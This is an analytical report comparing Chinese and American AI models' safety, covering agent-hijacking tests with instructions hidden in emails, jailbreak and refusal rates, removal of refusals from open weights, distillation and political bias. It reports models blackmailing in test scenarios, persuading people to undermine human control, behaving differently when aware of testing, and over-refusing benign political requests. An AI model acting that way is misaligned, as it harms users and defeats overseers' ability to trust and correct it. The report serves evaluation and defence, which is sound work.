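Anthropic's comparison probably overstates how well Claude withstands attacks, because a developer has usually had the chance to fix the weaknesses its own staff know about. An outside team might find others. But the figures for GLM-5.3 don't depend on Claude's performance, and Irregular's result makes them more credible.

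Axios reported that Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights to test and strengthen its safeguards, which makes these findings disappointing. A couple of weeks of work may have improved the safeguards, but not enough to make them resist simple attacks.

### Agent hijacking

GLM-5.2's best results were in hijacking tests. CAISI gave each model tools for working with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, then hid an attacker's instructions in that material. It tested twelve combinations, pairing each of four malicious tasks with each of the three places to hide the instructions. For each combination, it used practice scenarios to find the most effective of 31 public attacks against that model, then tried that attack on new scenarios. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

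A developer can train a model against attacks that are already public, so this result alone could overstate the model's resistance. In earlier work on hijacking, CAISI found that a system that withstands known attacks may have other weaknesses, and concluded that tests need to adapt to the system. It therefore also tested GLM-5.2 with an automated program that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

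CAISI ran the adaptive test on only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs per model, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the finding that public attacks failed. The American models also had their system-level safeguards on. Those safeguards probably matter less here than in the biology tests, because a classifier for dangerous biology would not flag an instruction to forward somebody's email. But any filter for hidden instructions would help the American models, and a self-hosted GLM-5.2 would lack it.

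CAISI also recommends measuring the effect of repeated attempts. If 1% of malicious emails hijack an agent, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Differences that look negligible in a single trial therefore matter to a business whose agent reads many messages from strangers. They matter less for an agent that reads only its owner's files, because attackers have far fewer chances to reach it.

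Less than ten months after the DeepSeek evaluation, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, resisted every public attack that CAISI tried. This result makes it hard to treat DeepSeek's vulnerability to hijacking as a general problem with Chinese models. A company that wants to run an agent on its own servers would learn more from these test results than from the developers' nationality.

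### Complete services and weights alone

In CAISI's July 2026 refusal tests, the American models (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5) had their public filters on, while the Chinese models had only their trained refusals. The American models' advantage could therefore come partly or wholly from the filters.

Suppose a model alone would answer a share *m* of harmful requests, and a filter blocks a share *k* of the requests it would have answered. The compliance rate that a tester sees is then

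*m* × (1 − *k*)

A model that would answer 40% of harmful requests, behind a filter that blocks 80% of those, has a compliance rate of 8%, the same as an unfiltered model that refuses 92%. The two would look identical to a tester, but an attacker with a copy of the weights would face only the trained refusals, which are much weaker in the filtered model.

By the same formula, filters could explain the whole gap in the 2025 DeepSeek results only if the American models without filters answered 94% of the requests, as R1-0528 did, and the filters blocked about 91% of those requests, bringing the rate down to 8%. The result for gpt-oss makes this unlikely if CAISI ran its weights without a filter. Ticong writes that CAISI ran all the models from local weights. That cannot be right for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public, but it is plausible for gpt-oss and DeepSeek. The July 2026 comparison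 can't be checked this way because all four American models were closed.

A model's apparent safety can depend heavily on how users access it. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an independent audit, compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service, which applies Moonshot's filter, with the published weights hosted by Together without that filter. On Together, K3 refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and 4% of harmless ones. On Moonshot's service, it refused 98% of unsafe prompts and 70% of harmless ones.

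On those figures, Moonshot's service blocked about 85% of the unsafe prompts that the weights alone would have let through. It also blocked most of the harmless prompts, so its high refusal rate partly reflects poor judgement. The filter may not account for the whole difference, because Agarwal left K3's reasoning on in one set-up and off in the other. An appendix to the audit lists different figures for this test, which is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its exact size.

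Other results in the audit changed just as much. K3 tried to persuade people to undermine human control in 7% of relevant tests on Moonshot's service and 95% on Together's. Agarwal concludes that a single headline score for K3 would be misleading. The same is probably true of many models, and a country's average has the same problem when testers access its models in different ways.

The audit also shows that a Chinese service can be more restrictive than an American one. On a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, Moonshot's service returned nothing for 93% of the items that Agarwal counts as benign. Anthropic's filter blocked 757 of 1,273 questions (59%) for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tester who used only the companies' own services might conclude that Chinese safeguards were too strict.

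Compliance rates also miss protections that act after the model answers. During the audit, GPT-4o answered Agarwal's biology questions without any interruption that Agarwal could trace to OpenAI's usage monitoring. Two days after the first batch of questions, OpenAI revoked the auditor's access key for prohibited biological use. In a refusal test, GPT-4o would have seemed to have no protection. A real attacker would have lost the account, but might already have had the answers and could have tried to open another account. Nobody could revoke the access of an attacker who ran Kimi K3 privately.

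CAISI's design suits an organisation choosing between a subscription to Claude and its own copy of GLM-5.2. It is a poor guide for someone choosing between two hosted services, and it can't isolate the effect of national origin. CAISI could fairly easily find out how much of the American advantage is in the models themselves by repeating the refusal tests on the unfiltered American versions it used to measure capability.

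Even that would compare closed models with open ones. Nobody appears to have published the same test for a matched pair such as Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Variation within each country

In several outside tests, Chinese developers differed more from one another than Chinese and US developers differed on average. *The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) reports results from Holistic AI, a San Francisco company that sells AI governance tools. The company gave each model about 300 prompts and measured how often it answered safely and how often it resisted a jailbreak.

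| Model | Country and release | Safe answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | US, closed | over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | China, open | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | US, closed | over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | China, open | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | China, open | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | China, open | 81% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | China, open | 87% | 32% |

The five Chinese models resisted 69% of jailbreaks on average, about 30 percentage points less than the two American ones. But the Chinese results range from 32% to 100%, and Alibaba's two models, Qwen 3 VL and QwQ, are 52 points apart. A purchasing rule based on nationality would exclude not only QwQ but also MiniMax M2, which did as well as Claude.

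Holistic AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells a platform for supervising such models and Kerravala recommends it to readers. The jailbreaks also seem to have been fairly mild. DeepSeek V3.2 Exp resisted 87% of them, whereas CAISI's jailbreak succeeded against R1-0528 almost every time. These are different models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the attacks differed too. M2 withstood every jailbreak in this test, but a more determined attacker might still get past it.

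Agarwal found almost the reverse of the usual national order on StrongREJECT, a fixed set of 313 harmful prompts on which a lower score is safer. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.032, Kimi K3 0.048 and GPT-4o 0.053, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.203. Claude's score is weak for a recent model from Anthropic, the company with the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index.

The StrongREJECT scores don't show that DeepSeek is safer than Claude. The benchmark is public and dates from 2024, so developers have had time to train their models on similar prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did very well on StrongREJECT but very badly in the FAR.AI tests, which is hard to explain unless StrongREJECT mainly measures resistance to familiar attacks. One researcher did the audit, and Moonshot had not yet responded to it. It is still a useful warning that the American lead depends on the test.

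The audit found even wider variation in a scenario where each model had an opportunity for blackmail. DeepSeek V4 Pro used blackmail in 98% of runs, GPT-4o in 13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Kimi K3 used it in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22 to 26% on Together's, depending on how Agarwal classified the answers. K3's rate was therefore below GPT-4o's on Moonshot's service but above it on Together's, and far below DeepSeek's on both. K3's output usually mentioned that it was in a test, so the model could behave differently in real use.

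Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai and other institutions compared recent models in *A Safety Report*. On standard safety benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest average rate of safe answers, 91.59%, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 88.06%. Because a team based largely in China has no obvious reason to favour American models, this is better evidence of an American lead than another result from an American agency or company. Under deliberate attack, however, all the models, including the American ones, became highly vulnerable, and their rates of safe answers fell below 6% in the worst cases.

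Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines more extreme risks in both Chinese and Western models. It includes tests of cyber offence and of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself, and a study of how OpenClaw, an AI agent, behaves on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. These tests measure what models can do and how they act, so they are of limited help in ranking models on refusal.

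*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) comes closest to controlling for release method, because it covers only open-weight models, from developers in several countries. Its multi-turn attacks, which are spread over several messages, succeeded 25.86% of the time against the most resistant model, Gemma-3-1B-IT from the American company Google, and 92.78% of the time against the least resistant, Mistral Large-2 from France. Gemma's result is weak evidence about frontier models, because a model with about a billion parameters can give an attacker little help anyway.

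Attacks spread over several messages succeeded up to ten times as often as single-message attacks. CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests and the prompts in Agarwal's audit were all single messages, so both tests probably underestimate what an attacker could get from a longer conversation. The size of the error may differ between models, so testing with longer conversations could also change which models appear safest.

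## Experiments on whether safeguards survive copying and modification

Testers measure a model in one setting, but other people then host it, alter it, train their own models on its answers, or use it in another language. These changes have different effects on its refusals, filters and dangerous knowledge.

| What changes | Trained refusals | Developer's filters | Dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
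| Another company hosts the same weights | Stay, unless the host changes them | Stay behind | Stays |
| A user alters the weights | Can disappear | Stay behind | Stays, and may grow |
| Another developer distils the model | Mostly left out, unless the developer copies them on purpose | Stay behind | Partly copied |
| A user switches language | May weaken | May weaken | Mostly stays |

### The same weights on another host

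In Agarwal's audit, Kimi K3 refused fewer unsafe prompts on Together's service, which lacked Moonshot's filter, than on Moonshot's own. A new host can also add filters that the developer never had, which can make the model safer. The same is true of American open-weight models such as gpt-oss.

Two hosts that offer a model under the same name may run different versions of it, because many hosts store each weight less precisely to save memory. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit original because Z.ai appeared to serve the 8-bit one. CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. This is good evidence that the compressed model was as capable as the original, but neither test contains harmful requests, so the results don't show whether compression affected the model's refusals.

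A host could pass requests to a different model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as Kimi's. It makes a similar allegation against DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with both companies and bases these allegations on its own records. If the allegation about Moonshot is true, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service may sometimes have measured Claude's refusals instead of Kimi's. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem.

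### Weights altered by the user

People with enough skill and computing power can remove the refusals from open weights of any national origin. For a serious attacker, then, a model's capabilities without refusals matter most. CAISI did not test how GLM-5.2 behaves without its refusals.

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss before publishing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers acted as attackers and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They gave it a web browser for the biology tasks and trained it on hacking puzzles for the cyber tasks.

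The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This is a better test of an open model than any refusal rate, because it assumes the refusals will fail. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and an attacker with better methods or more computing power could get further than its researchers did. The result also applies only to gpt-oss, and Z.ai's jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests the worst case for a newer model could be much worse.

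OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open models, including Chinese ones, so its case for publishing depended partly on what Chinese developers had already released. A Chinese developer could cite gpt-oss to justify its own release in the same way. If each company asks only how much its release adds to what is already available, the danger can grow in small steps even though no company finds its own release unacceptable.

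Users can also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that further training on ordinary, harmless data weakened the refusals of two American models, the open-weight Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). A company that trains a model further for its own work should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards, whoever made the model.

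### What distillation copies

Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that large AI companies routinely distil their own models, and that Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models this way. The dispute is about developers who distil another company's model without permission.

The developer sends prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then adjusts the weights of its own model, the student, to make those answers more likely. In the simplest version, training reduces the average of

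−log *p*(*y* | *x*)

over all the saved pairs, where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student gives the teacher's answer *y* to the prompt *x*. A prompt that is not in the collection contributes nothing to this average.

A developer who wants a better programming model will mostly collect programming tasks. It has little reason to ask for help with crimes, and would probably discard any refusals because they are useless as examples of good code. The student model therefore gets thousands of examples of solved problems and hardly any of when to decline. Copying the teacher model's answers also does not copy its filters.

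The collection may also lack the teacher's hacking skill, if the teacher's filters block answers that show it. But hacking skill is easier to acquire indirectly than refusals are, because ordinary programming answers teach abilities used in writing exploits, such as following how a program uses memory, but don't teach a model to refuse a request for ransomware.

Anthropic reports that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contained little about either subject. Anthropic gives no figures and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so its claim deserves less weight than a published experiment would.

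A distilled model can still refuse harmful requests, because its developer can train refusals separately. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distilling Claude on a large scale, yet GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's tests. A developer could also copy the teacher's refusals deliberately by including harmful prompts when it collects the teacher's responses.

In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The loss usually needn't be deliberate, since a copy will lose most of the protections if its developer does nothing about safety. The memo also acknowledges that the copies do not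 fully reproduce the originals (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

### The allegation against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's launch, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, then Anthropic's best generally available model, to develop K3. He wrote "We have information" but did not publish it. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded" and that Moonshot did not immediately respond.

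Moonshot had denied a similar rumour the day before. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's enterprise business, said K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models and attributed its gains to original changes in its architecture. The changes included a more efficient way to handle long texts and a training method that, according to Huang, gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as others get from 40 trillion.

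Huang's explanation and the American allegation could both be largely true. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers distillation most relevant to post-training, the later stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks. Better architecture mainly helps with the earlier, much larger stage. So a company could build a strong model with its own methods and still use Claude's answers to finish it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who publicly attacked K3 for other reasons, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

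Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that some researchers immediately objected that the government had offered no evidence. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax in February of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Further evidence came in September, when Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone. According to MeriTalk, three American security agencies that month also named Moonshot as one of six Chinese companies running such campaigns, and Claude as one of the targets.

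Anthropic's September account supports only part of what Kratsios said. The campaigns it attributes to Chinese companies targeted Opus, Anthropic's less capable line, and most of the requests Moonshot forwarded also went to Opus. If Anthropic has attributed the accounts correctly, it is fairly likely that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers in some form. But the account does little to establish that Moonshot distilled Fable, or how much K3 gained. The government may have better evidence it has not released.

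K3 also sometimes called itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found this in a significant share of answers. A model can pick up the name innocently, because the web is full of text written by Claude. Greenblatt's analysis also appeared before Moonshot published K3's weights, so if Moonshot was forwarding requests to Claude, some of the answers might have come from Claude itself.

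Repeating the analysis on the downloaded weights would rule out that last possibility. Anthropic could also let an independent investigator compare its logged exchanges with K3's behaviour, looking for mistakes or turns of phrase that appear in both but not in other models. Moonshot could settle much of the question by giving the same investigator access to its post-training data, though few companies in either country would agree to that.

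Distillation has apparently continued with different teacher models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites an unnamed person familiar with Moonshot who said in November that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in a July meeting with American officials and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft.

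### Whether blocked answers explain Kimi K3's weak exploit scores

Kimi K3 was close to the best American models on many general tests but far behind them at building browser exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little exploit work. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with those classifiers off, so they measured skills that a company copying the public service could hardly have seen.

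The size of the gap to be explained depends on which model Moonshot copied. On ExploitBench, K3 scored far below the leading American models but only about six points below Opus 4.8, which CAISI had also tested with its filters off. If Moonshot copied Opus, as Anthropic's evidence suggests, that gap needs little explanation, because a student model often scores slightly below its teacher. The gap is still a little puzzling, since K3 beat Opus 4.8 on several general benchmarks, including programming ones. The large gap that prompted the hypothesis appears only if the teacher was Fable or an equally strong model.

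Anthropic's finding that dangerous skills can carry over from unrelated answers also weakens The Decoder's explanation but does not refute it. Some skill could carry over while the hardest part, taking full control of the browser, still required direct examples or a lot of practice. And K3 might have been weak at exploits because Moonshot did not train it for them.

Z.ai's experience is better evidence that blocking answers makes a difference. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. GLM-5.3 was much better at exploits than GLM-5.2, though nobody outside Z.ai can say how much the copied answers contributed.

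If that account is right, a strong filter on one model mostly leads copiers to use another. Protection then depends on the least guarded American model that is good enough to learn from, and a careless American company can add to a Chinese open-weight model's capabilities.

A company such as Anthropic could test The Decoder's idea with a controlled experiment, training two student models from the same base model on the same number of answers. One student would learn from Claude's public version, and the other from a version without the cyber filters. If the second did much better on ExploitBench, blocked answers would be a good explanation for a gap like K3's. If both improved about equally, the gap would need another explanation.

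Outsiders could more easily compare K3's scores across subjects. Anthropic also blocks sensitive biology requests, so a model distilled from Claude should be unexpectedly weak there too, but normal in neighbouring subjects that the filters don't cover. Outsiders could also test an open model of similar general ability whose developer had not distilled Claude. If that model was just as weak at exploits, there would be little reason to attribute K3's scores to distillation.

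### Chinese and English

The same weights can also behave less safely in another language, because a model learns to refuse from examples and fewer of those examples may be in that language. A keyword filter is also less effective in other languages if its list is mostly in Chinese.

China Media Project (2025) found signs of this when it tested three Chinese chatbots: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao and Baidu's Ernie 4.5. Its researcher Alex Colville asked each one eleven questions in Chinese and English, which began innocently and became increasingly suggestive of self-harm. All three urged him to seek professional help and gave emergency numbers. But a jailbreak that had failed in Chinese worked in English on DeepSeek and Ernie, which gave detailed information that could have helped someone attempt suicide, followed by warnings.

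Colville compared this favourably with ChatGPT's alleged conduct towards Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family sued OpenAI after his suicide. He thinks Chinese AI may be well ahead on this kind of safety. The comparison is uneven, because Raine's conversations were much longer than Colville's eleven questions, which he did not put to ChatGPT. The difference between languages is stronger evidence, since he used the same jailbreak on the same services, but chatbots' answers vary between attempts and he reports no repeated trials.

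Colville suggests that companies may regulate their English versions less strictly. Chinese regulators seem unlikely to be responsible for the good behaviour he saw in Chinese, because the sample test questions that accompany the content standard mostly treat health as a matter of online misinformation, and he found no questions about suicide. He used public apps and websites, so the weakness could be in the filters, the weights or both. Running the same questions several times on DeepSeek's downloaded weights would show whether the weakness remains when the model is copied.

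American developers have had the same kind of problem. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data, such as Bengali and Swahili, as in well-supported ones. They counted Chinese among the well-supported languages, so an American model's safeguards may weaken less in Chinese than either country's safeguards do in Bengali. Those models are now old, and the size of the effect has probably changed. A foreign buyer should still test a model in the languages its users speak, because a good refusal rate in English or Chinese may not hold in other languages.

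### Filtering dangerous material from training data

Refusals are easy to lose because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less to reveal if someone removes its refusals. This protection is the same on every host, and a model distilled from the original cannot acquire from it knowledge that the original never learned.

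*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest published experiment. The researchers, several of whom worked at UK AISI or the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the data for some of them. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about biological threats and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

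The researchers then attacked the models by training them on the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with protections added after training could withstand. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the roughly 550 billion used to train each model. A government laboratory could train on far more, so the experiment is better evidence of protection against individuals and small groups than against governments.

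The filtered models could also use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might find information its developer had removed from the training data. OpenAI also filtered some chemical, biological and nuclear material from gpt-oss's training data, so it made sense to let the altered model browse the web in its worst-case test.

Filters can also work less well. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reduced a model's accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%, without a significant loss elsewhere. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed

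(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7

or about a third of what the model knew beyond chance. The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, and a larger one might learn more from whatever the filter missed.

Both experiments concern weapons knowledge, and filtering is much less promising for hacking. The most dangerous biology depends on specialised facts and laboratory methods found in fairly few documents, and a model without most of them can still help a student or a family doctor. Hacking depends on knowing how software works and where it fails, which programmers also need to know to fix it. Removing everything useful for attacking Chrome would also remove much of what a model needs to learn how to write a browser.

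Hacking also gives a model more ways to make up for missing knowledge than biology does. On ExploitBench, for example, reasoning about the supplied code matters more than recall. A model can run an attempt, read the error and try again within seconds, while a biological experiment takes laboratory work and may fail for reasons that no text explains. A filter could remove collections of ready-made exploits, which might hinder beginners but would probably do little to stop a model that is already an excellent programmer.

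### Training that resists tampering

Developers can also train a model to withstand later changes. They repeatedly simulate an attack meant to restore a forbidden skill, then adjust the weights to make that attack less successful. Unlike filtering, this does not require training a new model from scratch. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported that their protections survived hundreds of steps of training meant to remove them.

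Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this method and a similar one and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. The defences had worked mainly against attacks like those their designers had tried. A modest weakness also matters more in an open-weight model than in a closed service, which the developer could repair.

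This affects how reassuring it is that Tencent and Moonshot recently decided to reduce their models' offensive cyber ability. If they did it by training the models to perform worse at hacking, someone with the weights may be able to restore much of the skill. The skill would probably be harder to recover if they left out the training that built it. Testers could check by training Kimi K3.1 Pro further on hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measuring how much ability returns for a given amount of training.

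## Tests for political bias, insecure code and hidden behaviour

Users can remove a model's refusals and hosts can replace its filters, but every copy of the weights includes any political slant or hidden behaviour the developer trained into them. If Chinese state influence makes a model riskier however it is released, the effect should appear in these tests. According to NIST, CAISI's 2025 report found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

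### Party narratives and political refusals

CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review. Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. Someone writing in English would therefore get two or three more such answers per hundred questions about China from DeepSeek than from an American model, a smaller difference than "four times as many" suggests.

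CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on an expanded set of questions, so the scores are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report. When tested in Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly as many as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It agreed with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Moonshot may have concentrated on Chinese because Chinese regulators presumably test models mainly in that language.

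Switching language does not always reduce the slant. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers gave three Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek, more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. The chatbots' filters and instructions may explain why they differed from Kimi. The slant can also change with an update. Earlier versions of R1 sometimes tried to answer sensitive questions in depth, but R1-0528 often gave party slogans instead, according to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025).

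The most careful comparison of refusals is *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2026 by two political scientists, Pan and Xu. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, with subjects taken from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and events that censors had removed from social media. For nearly every model, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

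| Model | Country | Refusals when asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Three GPT models and two versions of Llama 2 | US | 0 to 2.8% |

The Chinese developers' refusal rates span 50 percentage points, so a buyer who knows only that a model is Chinese can't predict how often it will refuse. But even ChatGLM, a forerunner of Z.ai's GLM models, refused more than three times as often as any American model. Release method doesn't explain this gap, because the open-weight Llama 2 and the closed GPT models all answered almost everything. These results are much clearer evidence that origin has an effect than the jailbreak tests, where one Chinese model did as well as Claude.

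To check whether the Chinese models simply refuse more questions of every kind, Pan and Xu also asked 30 less sensitive questions about Chinese politics. The gap between the two countries' models was much smaller on these. Asking in English reduced refusals, but by much less than the difference between Chinese and American models. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, which fits the view that regulation caused the refusals. But ChatGLM also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove the cause.

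A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Censorship could indirectly cause such an answer by leaving so little about Liu in the training data that the model makes something up.

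It is less clear how much of DeepSeek's censorship is in its weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested R1 and several comparison models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. R1's answers differed significantly from the others, but those from a version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. This suggests that DeepSeek's own service added much of the difference, or that Amazon's version had been altered. But CAISI found the slant in weights it ran itself, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature in both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 that it associates with alignment to the Chinese government. Some of the slant is therefore probably in the weights, but hosted versions can differ, so a buyer should test the one they plan to use.

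The same audit included 100 questions on politically sensitive American subjects and found no significant differences between models. This is weak evidence that American models have no political bias, because the comparison models were mostly Western. A bias they all shared would not show up as a difference between them, and R1 may have learned it too.

### Beijing-friendly answers from American models

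American models also become more favourable to Beijing when people write to them in Chinese. GPT-4o's Chinese answers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English ones 84% of the time, and Claude Opus's were 88.2% of the time. Osmonbekov (2026) reported these figures in Fortune, in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, from research published in Nature as *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

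These percentages can't be compared with CAISI's. CAISI counted how often a model agreed with misleading narratives, while Waight and colleagues asked which of two answers was friendlier to Beijing. If language made no difference, the Chinese-language answer would be chosen about half the time. An answer needs only a slightly warmer tone to be chosen, so Claude could score 88% while repeating hardly any falsehoods.

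Most of the ratings came from an AI model, which might have its own bias, but the researchers also had nine research assistants compare pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from. The assistants chose the Chinese answer 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time.

This can happen without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic asking for it. In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. If most Chinese web pages about a party congress repeat the party's phrases, the model learns that those phrases are the most likely way to continue a Chinese sentence about the congress. Censorship strengthens the effect by removing critical pages that would have taught the model other continuations. The model draws more on English text when it answers in English, so the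 same question can get an answer less favourable to the party.

Waight and colleagues found that about 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These made up 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language documents, and as much as 24% of those that mentioned particular leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who left those sites out would still keep most of the matching text. Commercial American models also completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to almost 10% of the time, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

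The researchers then tested for a causal effect by further training copies of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, on state-scripted news, other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other texts had a weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

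Nobody outside the companies can repeat that experiment on GPT-4o or Claude, so the explanation for those models remains an inference, though a good one, partly because the pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free.

This mechanism must affect Chinese models too, since they also learn from Chinese text. Some of DeepSeek's slant may therefore come from that text rather than from a regulator's order. But the text can't explain the whole gap in Pan and Xu's study, because the American models refused so few of the same questions in Chinese.

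American models also refuse some criticism of authoritarian leaders. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten models, mostly American, from an internet address in Australia. The models refused 34% of requests for flyers or poems criticising governments that restrict speech, and 14% of those criticising governments that permit it. Osmonbekov reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Two other American models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests for critical material. The board could not tell whether training data, safety training or a deliberate restriction caused the difference.

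These biases may be a good reason for a newspaper or a school to choose one model over another. They matter much less to a company that wants help with its accounts, unless political training also affects unrelated work.

### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, looked for such an effect in computer code. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, such as handling passwords or processing payments. They then added an irrelevant detail about the customer, for example that it was a bank based in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They tried 121 versions of these details, including one with none, and sent each prompt five times:

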